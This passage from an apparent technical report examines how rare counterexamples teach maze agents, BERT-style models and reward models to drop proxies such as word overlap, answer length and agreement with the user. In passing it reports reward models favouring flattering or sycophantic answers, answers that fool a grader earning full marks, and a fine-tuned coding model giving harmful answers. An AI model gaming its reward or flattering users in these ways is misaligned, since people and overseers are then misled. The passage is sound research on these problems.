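These results fit two explanations. One is that the mouse needs a certain number of distinguishing levels, regardless of their share. It failed with about 1,560 at a share of 0.1% and with about 1,170 at 0.01%. It succeeded with at most 11,700 at 0.1% and with 15,600 at 1%. A requirement of several thousand levels would explain all four results, and it would mean that more data of the same kind would eventually work at any share above zero.

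The other explanation is that the share of distinguishing levels itself matters, in which case a longer run might never be enough. For example, the mouse might partly lose what it learned from one such level before it encounters the next. At a share of 0.1%, about 77% of batches of 256 levels contain no distinguishing levels, and at 0.01%, about 97% contain none.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by keeping the share of distinguishing levels at 0.01% and training until the mouse has played 11,700 of them. This would take about 15 billion steps, ten times as many as the longest run. A run of 200 million steps took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so at the same speed the experiment would take around 50 hours.

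Even if only the number of distinguishing levels matters, the number needed depends on the task. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse still followed the proxy when 1% of its training levels were distinguishing, which came to about 15,600 levels. In CoinRun, about 2,000 different levels with random coins made a large difference, though the agents played each level repeatedly. All of these numbers are far above the few dozen exceptions that the Bayesian learner needed to overcome odds of 10^30 to 1.

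### Conspicuous proxies and narrow exceptions

The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish depends partly on how conspicuous the researchers made the dish. The cheese and the dish are otherwise interchangeable, since each is a single object in a random place and the level ends when the mouse reaches either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position in six of the nine layers of the mouse's input and gave the cheese only one. When they gave the dish a single layer too, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding layers for the dish made training much more likely to produce a mouse that went for it.

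The Bayesian calculation would suggest this, because a learner with a stronger initial preference for the proxy needs more exceptions to overcome it. A developer therefore can't apply one task's threshold to another. Even in the same data, a 1% share of exceptions might be enough for one proxy and far too little for a more conspicuous one.

It is hard to predict which features will be conspicuous to an agent. In one experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent usually preferred an object of the right colour to one of the right shape. But in Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour.

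Brown and Young also found that the order of training matters. Agents that trained on two objects in succession continued to value features of the first, even features that the second didn't have. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and valued the second object's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. For example, an agent trained to fetch red crosses and then red rings would learn to value red more, but might learn little about rings. A developer whose model already follows a proxy might therefore get worse results by continuing to train it on new data than by starting again with all the data. These experiments didn't involve rare exceptions, though, so this is only a possibility worth testing.

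The variety of the distinguishing levels may also matter. In a variant of Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated distinguishing levels with the cheese only in a square region around the corner, then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did poorly with every size of square. This may be because the distinguishing levels were rare rather than because their cheese was near the corner, since ordinary training also needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing when the cheese could be anywhere. The regret-based methods learned the goal with some of the squares, so levels with cheese near the corner can teach a mouse to fetch cheese from anywhere in the maze, at least if it trains on enough of them.

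### Choosing levels by regret

No program can search every possible level for the one with the highest regret, so practical methods keep a store of difficult levels and train on those. Prioritized level replay, the simpler of the two methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, alternates between two activities:

- The generator produces 256 new levels. The mouse plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each. The store holds 4,096 levels, and a new level enters it if its regret is high enough.
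- The mouse plays levels from the store and learns from them, and the program updates its estimates of the regret.

Suppose the mouse always runs to the corner. Its regret is close to zero in ordinary levels, where it finds the cheese there, and close to one in distinguishing levels, where it misses the cheese. Distinguishing levels therefore accumulate in the store, and their share of the mouse's training rises well above s. Once the mouse learns to fetch the cheese in those levels, its regret there falls and other levels can take their place.

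The more advanced method, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels. It makes 12 small random changes to a level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese, so they could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones but couldn't make an ordinary level distinguishing.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The researchers tried a practical estimate (the highest return the mouse had ever achieved in that level) and an ideal one (the exact value, which they calculated by solving the maze with a separate algorithm).

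In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the goal at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some learned it at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact calculation was the most robust, succeeding in all three kinds of maze at every positive share, down to 0.001%. At that share, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels during a run in either of the two cheese mazes. So a handful of distinguishing levels can be enough to teach the goal if training concentrates on them. Ordinary training fails at such shares partly because it gives these levels so little weight.

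A developer with a fixed dataset shouldn't expect the same result from 16 examples, however, because ACCEL made many new levels from its 16 and the simulator automatically supplied the correct reward for each. A company that trains a model on graded answers would have to write variants of its exceptions and pay someone to grade them. The exact calculation also gave the method information that developers rarely have. In the cheese mazes, regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training for the same number of learning steps, because the mouse also had to play levels that it didn't learn from.

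Selecting the levels where the mouse gets the lowest return works badly. If walls cut the cheese off from the mouse, every policy gets a return of zero, so the adversary will choose mazes like that. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels from the generator. The mice failed to learn even the ordinary task. With exact regret, the program would discard unsolvable levels, because the best possible return on them is zero and the mouse can't fall short of it.

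### Where selection by regret fails

If the share of distinguishing levels is zero and the edits can't create any, there are none to select. Most of the methods also stopped working at very small positive shares, because the generator produced too few distinguishing levels to fill the store. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese. Agents trained with it learned the goal even when the original generator never produced a distinguishing level, but those edits amount to a new source of data.

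Selection also depends on good estimates of regret. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. If its best attempt so far was poor, the estimate of what the level offers is too low, and so is the estimated regret. In the extreme case, if the mouse has followed the proxy on every attempt and never gotten a reward, its estimated regret is zero, even though its true regret may be as high as possible.

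*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness of regret estimates. In its example, an agent can walk straight to its destination in most mazes, but in a few it first has to find a key and open a door. Estimates based on the agent's best attempt tend to miss these difficult levels. Mead and colleagues instead use the agent's own forecasts of its return. If the agent reaches a position that it values at 0.9 but ends up with 0.2, they assume that the level offers at least 0.9 and count the difference of 0.7 as regret. In their experiments, this method identified difficult levels better than existing estimates.

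This method might also detect levels where a proxy fails. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner would forecast a high return as it approached, then lower its forecast sharply when it found no cheese there. But Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, so that training doesn't fill up with impossible levels. That rule would also exclude distinguishing levels in which the mouse follows the proxy every time. Their experiments concern levels that are hard to solve, not proxies, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

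If the adversary's choice of levels falls short of the highest possible regret by η, the bound in Theorem 2 on the loss in deployment rises from ε to ε + η. The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose some levels contain two closed boxes, one with a reward of 1 inside, and opening either box ends the level. No policy can average more than 0.5 on these levels, so the adversary can always force a regret of 0.5 by choosing them. A policy that loses up to 0.5 by following a proxy in other levels then does no worse against the adversary than a policy that follows the goal.

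This can also stop an agent from improving during training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once the agent's regret is within the bound on every level, the adversary picks only levels where regret can't fall any further. In the example, the mouse would spend its time guessing between boxes and get no practice in the levels where the proxy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that refining the objective along the lines Beukman and colleagues propose could solve this.

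Researchers may be able to extend minimax regret to cases where they don't know how strongly a proxy correlates with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests that future work train a policy to minimize its highest regret across the possible correlation strengths.

For the company with graded answers, the main obstacle would be errors in the grades. If about a third of the apparent exceptions to the preference for length are mistaken grades, as in the earlier calculation, a program that collects these exceptions would train the model on the mistakes too. The program would do even worse with the proxy "give answers the grader believes". An answer that fools the grader gets full marks, so the model's measured regret is zero, and the program would skip the cases that the company most needs to find.

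## What language models do with rare counterexamples

Unlike computer-generated mazes, text datasets usually already contain exceptions. In 2020, Tu and colleagues therefore removed exceptions from the training data and checked whether the models got worse.

In pretraining, their models learned to predict missing words in a very large collection of text. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a smaller dataset for one task, either MNLI or QQP. They wanted to know why pretrained models did better on exceptions than models trained only on the task data.

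### Removing the exceptions from MNLI

The table shows the accuracy of five models on ordinary test pairs from MNLI, on HANS (the test set for the word-overlap proxy) and on PAWS, a similar test set for models trained on QQP. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. The base models have about 110 million parameters and the large ones about 340 million.

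| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | HANS exceptions right, at least | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 43% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 48% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 54% | 39.5% |

The fifth column follows from the design of HANS, in which the word-overlap proxy gives the right answer for half of the pairs. A model that always follows the proxy therefore scores 50%. BERT-base scored 62.5%, so it must have gotten at least a quarter of the exceptions right, and more if it missed any pairs where the proxy works.

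To find out where this ability came from, Tu and colleagues took the MNLI pairs in which the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis and ranked them by word overlap. They removed more and more of the pairs with the most overlap, fine-tuning the models again each time, and accuracy on HANS fell. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't change accuracy on HANS.

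Removing the exceptions hurt performance even though pretraining was the same in both cases, so pretraining alone hadn't taught the models to handle "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor". The random removals show that the smaller dataset wasn't the problem either, so the models must have learned from the exceptions in MNLI. But the model trained from scratch had all the same exceptions and still scored 49.9%, so the exceptions weren't enough by themselves. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize from a small number of exceptions, but doesn't let it extrapolate to patterns that the training data lacks. RoBERTa-large was slightly more robust than the others when exceptions became scarce.

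At most 727 of the removed pairs were exceptions in the strict sense, so some of the effect may have come from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

BERT-base's results on the three parts of HANS also fit the idea that it learned from exceptions. It scored 75.8% where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, 59.1% where it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, and 52.7% where it is an unbroken string of words. The counts by McCoy and colleagues imply that MNLI has 189 exceptions of the first kind, 58 of the second, and 14 that are unbroken strings but not complete units. The model did best on the most common kind and worst on the rarest. This is weak support, because the three kinds may also differ in difficulty. But it suggests that developers should count each kind separately, because doubling MNLI would add only about 14 exceptions of the rarest kind.

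### Harder exceptions need more examples

Pretraining hardly helped on PAWS. It raised accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs from 83% to about 90%, but the pretrained models scored between 36% and 43% on PAWS, compared with 40.6% for the model trained from scratch. QQP contains 247 exceptions of the kind PAWS tests, about a third as many as MNLI has for word overlap. Tu and colleagues suspected that PAWS pairs were also harder to learn from.

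They tested this by fine-tuning models on the two test sets, using up to 11,990 pairs from each and keeping the rest for evaluation. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach 90% even with all 11,990 pairs. A program generated HANS from a few dozen templates, while PAWS came from swapping words in real questions and having people check the results. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS, and grammatically more complex. The models did worst on the longest and most complex PAWS sentences.

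These curves probably exaggerate how easy the HANS exceptions are to learn, because the evaluation pairs came from the same templates as the training pairs. They also don't show how many exceptions a model would need if they were mixed with hundreds of thousands of ordinary pairs. The number needed does depend on the proxy. A few hundred exceptions taught BERT something about word overlap in MNLI, but it still made mistakes after training on thousands of PAWS pairs. Exceptions make up only 0.068% of QQP. At that rate, a developer would need more than 7 million question pairs to collect 5,000 exceptions, about 20 times the size of the dataset.

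Adding data for other tasks was an easier way to improve accuracy. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with MNLI and two other datasets of sentence pairs, its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 exceptions from QQP, accuracy fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random QQP pairs instead left it at 44.3%, as did removing the 727 exceptions from MNLI. Most of the gain therefore depended on 228 pairs that were already in QQP, and the additional datasets seem to have helped BERT learn more from them.

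### When to stop training

Developers commonly fine-tune a model like BERT for three or four passes over the data, because accuracy on ordinary test examples stops rising by then. Tu and colleagues continued for 20 passes. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until around the tenth. Accuracy on high-overlap exceptions from MNLI's validation set, which the model had not trained on, also kept rising until around the tenth pass, so the model was still learning something that applied to new exceptions.

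A likely reason is that ordinary examples dominate the average loss until the model fits them well. Suppose exceptions make up 0.2% of the data. After a few passes, the loss averages 0.1 on ordinary examples and 3 on exceptions, so the exceptions account for about 6% of the total. If further training cuts the loss on ordinary examples to 0.001 while the loss on exceptions stays at 3, the exceptions account for about 86%, and most of any further improvement has to come from fitting them.

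A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned much from the exceptions, and wrongly conclude that the dataset contains too few of them. Stopping when validation loss is lowest could be even worse. Tu and colleagues saw that loss rise during the later passes while accuracy stayed about the same, possibly because the model became less confident in answers that were still correct. A better approach is to set aside some exceptions, test the model on them after every pass, and stop when accuracy on them levels off.

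Longer training may not explain all of the improvement. McCoy and colleagues measured 53.8% on HANS for BERT-base, and Tu's longer training reached 62.5%. But Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues got 62.9% after only three passes, so something else in the training setup must also matter. They then trained the model for three more passes over part of the data. Its accuracy on HANS rose only to 63.6% with 63,390 random examples, but to 70.5% with the same number of forgettable examples, which a simpler model had forgotten or never learned. Training on the forgettable examples also lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs from 84.4% to 83.1%. Additional training therefore seems to help most when it includes many examples that the proxy gets wrong.

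### Reward models that favour long answers

In MNLI and QQP, well under 1% of examples contradict the proxy. In the comparisons that developers use to train reward models, the shorter answer wins far more often than that, yet the models still learn to favour length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this on three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. For each dataset, they trained a reward model from a 7-billion-parameter language model and had it score eight answers to the same question. The table shows the correlations between the lengths of those answers and their scores.

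| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Longer answer wins | Correlation with length | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 19,600 | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a website | 100,000 | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 40,000 | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

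In WebGPT, about 44% of the labels, or roughly 8,700 pairs, favor the shorter answer. Length still had a strong influence on the reward model's scores. Correlation measures how much of the variation in the scores follows length, not how often the longer answer wins. A reward model that had learned only length would have a correlation of 1 but would choose the winning answer only 55.7% of the time. The WebGPT model was right 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little that was more useful than length. Here the goal is harder to detect than its proxy, so more comparisons will help only if they make the model better at judging quality.

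Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training data by length. For each difference in length, they discarded pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one. In WebGPT, this removed the model's preference for length, but its accuracy fell almost to chance. In Stack, the model trained on balanced data was still right 61.9% of the time, so it had learned something about quality that didn't depend on length. In RLCD, the model's scores correlated with length about as strongly as before, even though length no longer predicted the winner in the balanced data.

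A possible explanation lies in how the models learned individual pairs of answers. On most pairs, the models never became confident either way. When they were confidently right, the longer answer had usually won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually chosen a longer answer that lost. So a small set of easy pairs may have taught the models to favour length, while they learned little from most of the pairs in which the shorter answer won.

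Singhal and colleagues got better results with a different kind of data. They paired a losing answer to one question with a winning answer to another, and labeled the losing answer as better because it at least addressed the question. This reduced the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy on any of the datasets. The new labels favor relevance, which the models could apparently detect. The answer labeled better may also be the shorter one slightly more often than not, since winning answers tend to be longer and are labeled worse in these pairs.

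The three datasets can't show whether more of the same data would help. The correlation is lowest for Stack, which has the most pairs, but Stack also differs in its questions and the source of its labels. A direct test would be to train reward models on random subsets of Stack of different sizes and measure the correlation for each. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor the more recent reward model studies discussed below did this.

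### What newer reward models have learned

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied four reward models trained on a widely used collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained a list or similar formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, so almost half of those pairs contradict a preference for jargon.

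To see what the reward models had learned, the researchers used a language model to add one feature, such as jargon, to answers while changing as little else as possible. They compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those testing formatting. People also liked formatted answers, so the reward models' strong preference for them was mostly not an error.

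The researchers then fine-tuned the models on additional pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose by about four points for excessive agreement with the user and about five for formatting. Each feature had only 100 test questions, so changes this small could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the models had favoured those two features no more than people did.

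New data can also replace a proxy with its opposite. *One Bias After Another* found that an older reward model favoured long answers to mathematics questions, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalized long answers. These newer models sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. If the company that trains on graded answers commissions only short correct answers and long wrong ones, a model could fit them all by learning that short answers are good. The company also needs enough long correct answers and short wrong ones.

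A model may also move from one proxy to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model, subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither change happened when they trained it without the penalty. They prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish this outcome from a successful correction, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The tester also has to examine the answers the language model gives after training against the corrected reward. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without adding another.

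### Reward models that agree with the user

A preference for answers that agree with the user is harder to remove, partly because some labels support it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research finding that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. More comparisons from the same annotators would therefore add evidence for the proxy as well as against it.

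*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on questions where each model ranked the correct answer first. When a wrong suggestion from the user was added, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Two of the models shared a developer and training process but started from language models of different sizes. The one with 0.6 billion parameters favoured the wrong suggestion 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the one with 8 billion. A developer might therefore reduce this bias by starting from a larger model, without collecting new comparisons.

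The researchers could reduce the preference for length by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while reading an answer. But they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions this way without making the models less likely to accept correct ones or causing other problems. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of the intended goal, so good data has to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

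A company might have language models label the new comparisons to save money. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models, including GPT-4o, chose the answer that agreed excessively with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Labels from such models would contain more evidence for the proxy than human labels, so they would not be more data of the same kind.

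### Fine-tuning with a controlled share

These reward-model studies used existing data, so they couldn't vary the share of exceptions while keeping everything else the same. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) controlled the share directly in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on arithmetic, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. In one dataset, only the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. In another, all the correct answers were numbers from 1 to 5. Either 10% or 90% of the training examples followed the misleading pattern, and they tested each model on a wider range of questions.

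Increasing the pattern from 10% to 90% greatly reduced accuracy when the pattern was replying "no answer" to questions about documents. In arithmetic, accuracy changed little and sometimes rose. On most of the document questions, models that learned by imitating correct answers scored about 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for models that learned from preferences between answers. The preference methods did better in arithmetic. Larger models may have been more robust overall, but the evidence was inconclusive.

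Since 2020, experiments of this kind have moved from models that choose a label to models that write whole answers, and from 340 million parameters to 70 billion. They haven't tested rarer exceptions. Even when 90% of the data followed the pattern, exceptions made up the other 10%, more than 50 times the share of word-overlap exceptions in MNLI.

Some of that 10% may not have been exceptions. The incorrect answers never contained the date, so neither answer had one in those pairs. A model that imitates correct answers would learn from them that a date isn't necessary. A method that only compares the two answers would learn nothing about dates from them, because an answer with a date never loses to one without. A repeat of the experiment should include pairs in which the wrong answer has the date.

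### What pretraining may already have supplied

Tu's results could also mean that pretraining had already taught the models the intended concept, such as how word order changes meaning, and that the exceptions in MNLI only led them to use it. The removal experiment doesn't rule this out. Without the exceptions, nearly every pair with high overlap had the label that the proxy predicts, so a model that had already learned how word order changes meaning could fit almost all of them without using that knowledge.

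*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats fine-tuning as a process that can select the wrong feature from those a model learned in pretraining. On this view, pretraining can supply both the intended goal and its proxy. The paper discusses a coding model that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after developers fine-tuned it on insecure code. The proposed method removed these answers and kept 98% of the model's gains on the coding task.

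How many exceptions a data buyer needs depends on which explanation is right. If exceptions only lead a model to use a concept it already has, a few dozen might be enough. If the model has to learn the concept from them, it could need thousands, covering every relevant kind.

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of counterexample and testing it on others can show whether it already understands word order or has learned narrower patterns. A model that already understands word order should improve on every kind. BERT's uneven scores on HANS suggest that it learned narrower patterns, as does its failure on the passive sentences that McCoy and colleagues had left out of its training. A much larger model might behave differently, so these results may not hold for current systems.

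A second test would use a goal that pretraining can't have supplied, such as an invented grammar in which a made-up word reverses who did what to whom. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the same model on either ordinary English or the invented grammar, with 0, 50, 500 or 5,000 exceptions. If 50 exceptions are enough in ordinary English but the invented grammar takes 5,000, pretraining probably supplied the concept. If both take about the same number, the model is probably learning the concept from the exceptions.

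A model may follow the proxy even if it has the intended concept. The reward models that ranked a user's mistaken answer first had all ranked the correct answer first when the user made no suggestion.

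## Reweight or subsample, and check for memorization

A developer who already has some decorrelating examples can make training depend on them more without collecting new data, either by giving them extra weight or by discarding most of the ordinary examples. Both methods raise the decorrelating examples' effective share of the training data but not their number. Both can fail if the model memorizes those examples, which a simple test can detect.

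### Three changes to the training loss

To use these methods, the developer has to know the proxy and sort the examples into groups by the proxy and the label. Suppose the company has 100,000 graded answers, 2% of which contradict proxy A, "give long answers":

| Group | Answers | Share of the data | Weight under reweighting | Answers left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, pass | 49,000 | 49% | 2.04 | 1,000 |
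| Short, fail | 49,000 | 49% | 2.04 | 1,000 |
| Short, pass | 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Long, fail | 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |

Average-loss training minimizes the mean of ℓ_i, the loss on example i, over all N examples:

L_average = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i

Reweighting divides each example's loss by p_g, the share of the training data that belongs to its group g:

L_reweighted = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i / p_g

Each group now has the same total weight, so a short answer that passed counts 49 times as much as a long one that passed. Developers often get the same effect by drawing examples from each group equally often.

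*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) minimizes the mean loss of whichever group is currently worst, where n_g is the number of training examples in group g:

L_DRO = max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ_i, summing over the examples in g

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues published an algorithm for doing this with large neural networks. It keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. When the model sees an example with loss ℓ, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the model by a step proportional to the group's weight. Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25 and η is 0.1. An example with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight by 22%, to about 0.29 after rescaling. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until the model handles them better. A pass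 over the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

Reweighting uses fixed weights, which don't adapt in this way. This can matter when some groups are harder to fit than others. In MultiNLI, where negation is a proxy for contradiction, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% with average-loss training, 64.8% with reweighting and 77.7% with group DRO. Reweighting seemed to overemphasize the rarest group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region), some fixed set of weights leads to the same solution as group DRO. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, there may be no such weights.

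Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, then applies average-loss training to the remaining examples. The company would keep 4,000 of its 100,000 answers.

These methods fail if a proxy is perfectly correlated with the goal, because the minority groups are then empty. The developer has no examples in them to reweight, and subsampling every group to the size of an empty one would leave no data.

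### Compare training exceptions with new ones

To test for memorization, the developer sets some exceptions aside before training. If the model gets nearly all of its training exceptions right but many of the new ones wrong, it has memorized at least some of them. The results that Sagawa and colleagues report for CelebA, where blond men are the rare group, show how this looks in practice:

| Training method | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images | All test images |
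|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 100% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Average loss, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |

With standard settings, both networks memorized the rare group's training examples. Group DRO didn't help because the network could reach almost zero loss on every training group, which left little loss to reduce in even the worst group.

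The penalty is a form of *regularization*, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. It adds the sum of the network's squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised the constant from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the network could no longer fit every image. Under average-loss training, it got most of the worst group wrong even on the training images. This failure differs from memorization because the network never fitted those exceptions. Under group DRO, it fitted most of the worst group, and this carried over to new images.

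The accuracy on all test images doesn't reveal any of this. It is highest for the network that does worst on the rare group.

Regularization has to suit the model. A stronger penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, but stopping group DRO training early raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

A small group will usually have some gap between training and test accuracy even if the model has learned the goal. On Waterbirds, group DRO with a strong penalty had a gap of 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group (56 images) and 1.0 for the largest (3,498). Sagawa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss when choosing the worst group, where C is a constant and n_g is the group's size, so that training fits small groups more closely. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%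 on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

Wrong labels can make a model appear to have memorized exceptions when it has learned the goal. In the earlier calculation, about a third of the company's apparent exceptions were grading mistakes. A model that followed the goal perfectly on new answers would score only 67% on such exceptions, because the mistaken grades would count its correct answers as wrong. If it had also fitted the mistakes in its training data, its results would look like memorization. The company should have careful graders recheck the exceptions it sets aside. With 200 of these exceptions, it can measure the model's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points.

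Near-copies cause the opposite error, because a network that recognizes a man's face from training can correctly classify a held-out portrait of him. All the pictures of one person, or copies of one text, should go on the same side of the split.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces memorization to a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on minority training examples but barely affect accuracy on majority ones. This supports the view that the network handles the exceptions separately from other examples. A developer doesn't need to find these neurons to detect the problem.

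### Larger networks with the same exceptions

In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues studied how a model's size affects how it handles exceptions. They used reweighting to train networks of the same design, with widths from 1 to 96, on CelebA. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on training images and 25.6% on test images. In wider networks, training error fell to zero but worst-group test error rose to more than 60%.

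The Waterbirds experiment used a simpler model that combines the outputs of a fixed, pretrained network in up to 10,000 random ways. The best version used 90 combinations and had a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Versions large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%. On both datasets, larger models had lower average errors.

With average-loss training, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Making the model smaller therefore helped only when combined with reweighting.

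Subsampling reversed the effect of network size. Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to 1,387 images per group, which left 3.4% of the training set in total. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The narrowest network, trained on all the images with reweighting, had a similar average error (11.3%) but a worst-group error of 25.6%. Both sets contained the same 1,387 images of blond men, so removing about 157,000 other images seems to have made these more useful for training.

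The researchers then created artificial data to find out what makes large models fail. Of 3,000 examples, 10% were exceptions, and the goal feature was much noisier than the proxy. With reweighting, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for the largest ones. Large models did better than small ones when the researchers replaced the proxy with random noise or made exceptions half of the data. They also did well when the goal feature was clear enough relative to the proxy. The large models' higher error therefore came from having both rare exceptions and a proxy that was clearer than the goal feature.

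### When memorizing the exceptions costs less

Sagawa and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple model with three kinds of input. The goal feature is a number centred on +1 or −1, according to the label, with a variance of at least 1. Even at the minimum variance, it has the wrong sign in 16% of examples. The proxy feature gives the proxy's value almost exactly. The remaining inputs, or noise features, are random numbers unrelated to the label.

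With enough noise features, each example's random numbers identify it. The model can then memorize an example, which here means putting weight on that example's numbers to correct its prediction there with almost no effect on its other predictions.

The learner is logistic regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the inputs. If one set of weights fits all the examples, many do. Without regularization, long training leads to the solution that gets every example right by a fixed margin with the smallest sum of squared weights. Reweighting the examples doesn't change this solution, because every example has to meet the same margin whatever its weight in the loss.

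The sum of squared weights therefore works as a cost, and memorizing an example adds to it. A solution based on the proxy gets the ordinary examples right and has to memorize the exceptions. A solution based on the goal feature has to memorize every example where that feature is wrong or too weak, and these are a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. Let n be the number of training examples and m the number of exceptions. The two bounds are:

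cost of using the proxy ≤ a + b × m

cost of using the goal feature ≥ c × n

Here a, b and c are positive constants. If exceptions are rare enough, the first cost is lower, and training favours the proxy.

The full proof also covers solutions that use both features. It shows that the worst-group error is very likely to be at least two thirds if there are at least 100 exceptions, they make up at most 1 in 2,001 examples, the proxy feature is clear enough, and there are enough noise features of limited size. With unlimited data and no noise features, reweighting gets an error below one quarter when exceptions make up 1 in 2,001 examples.

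Subsampling works in this model because it removes many of the ordinary examples that a goal-based solution would have to memorize. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. When extreme values are common, balancing the groups lowers the worst-group error because a large group tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and these can shift the boundary.

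### Whether more data changes the comparison

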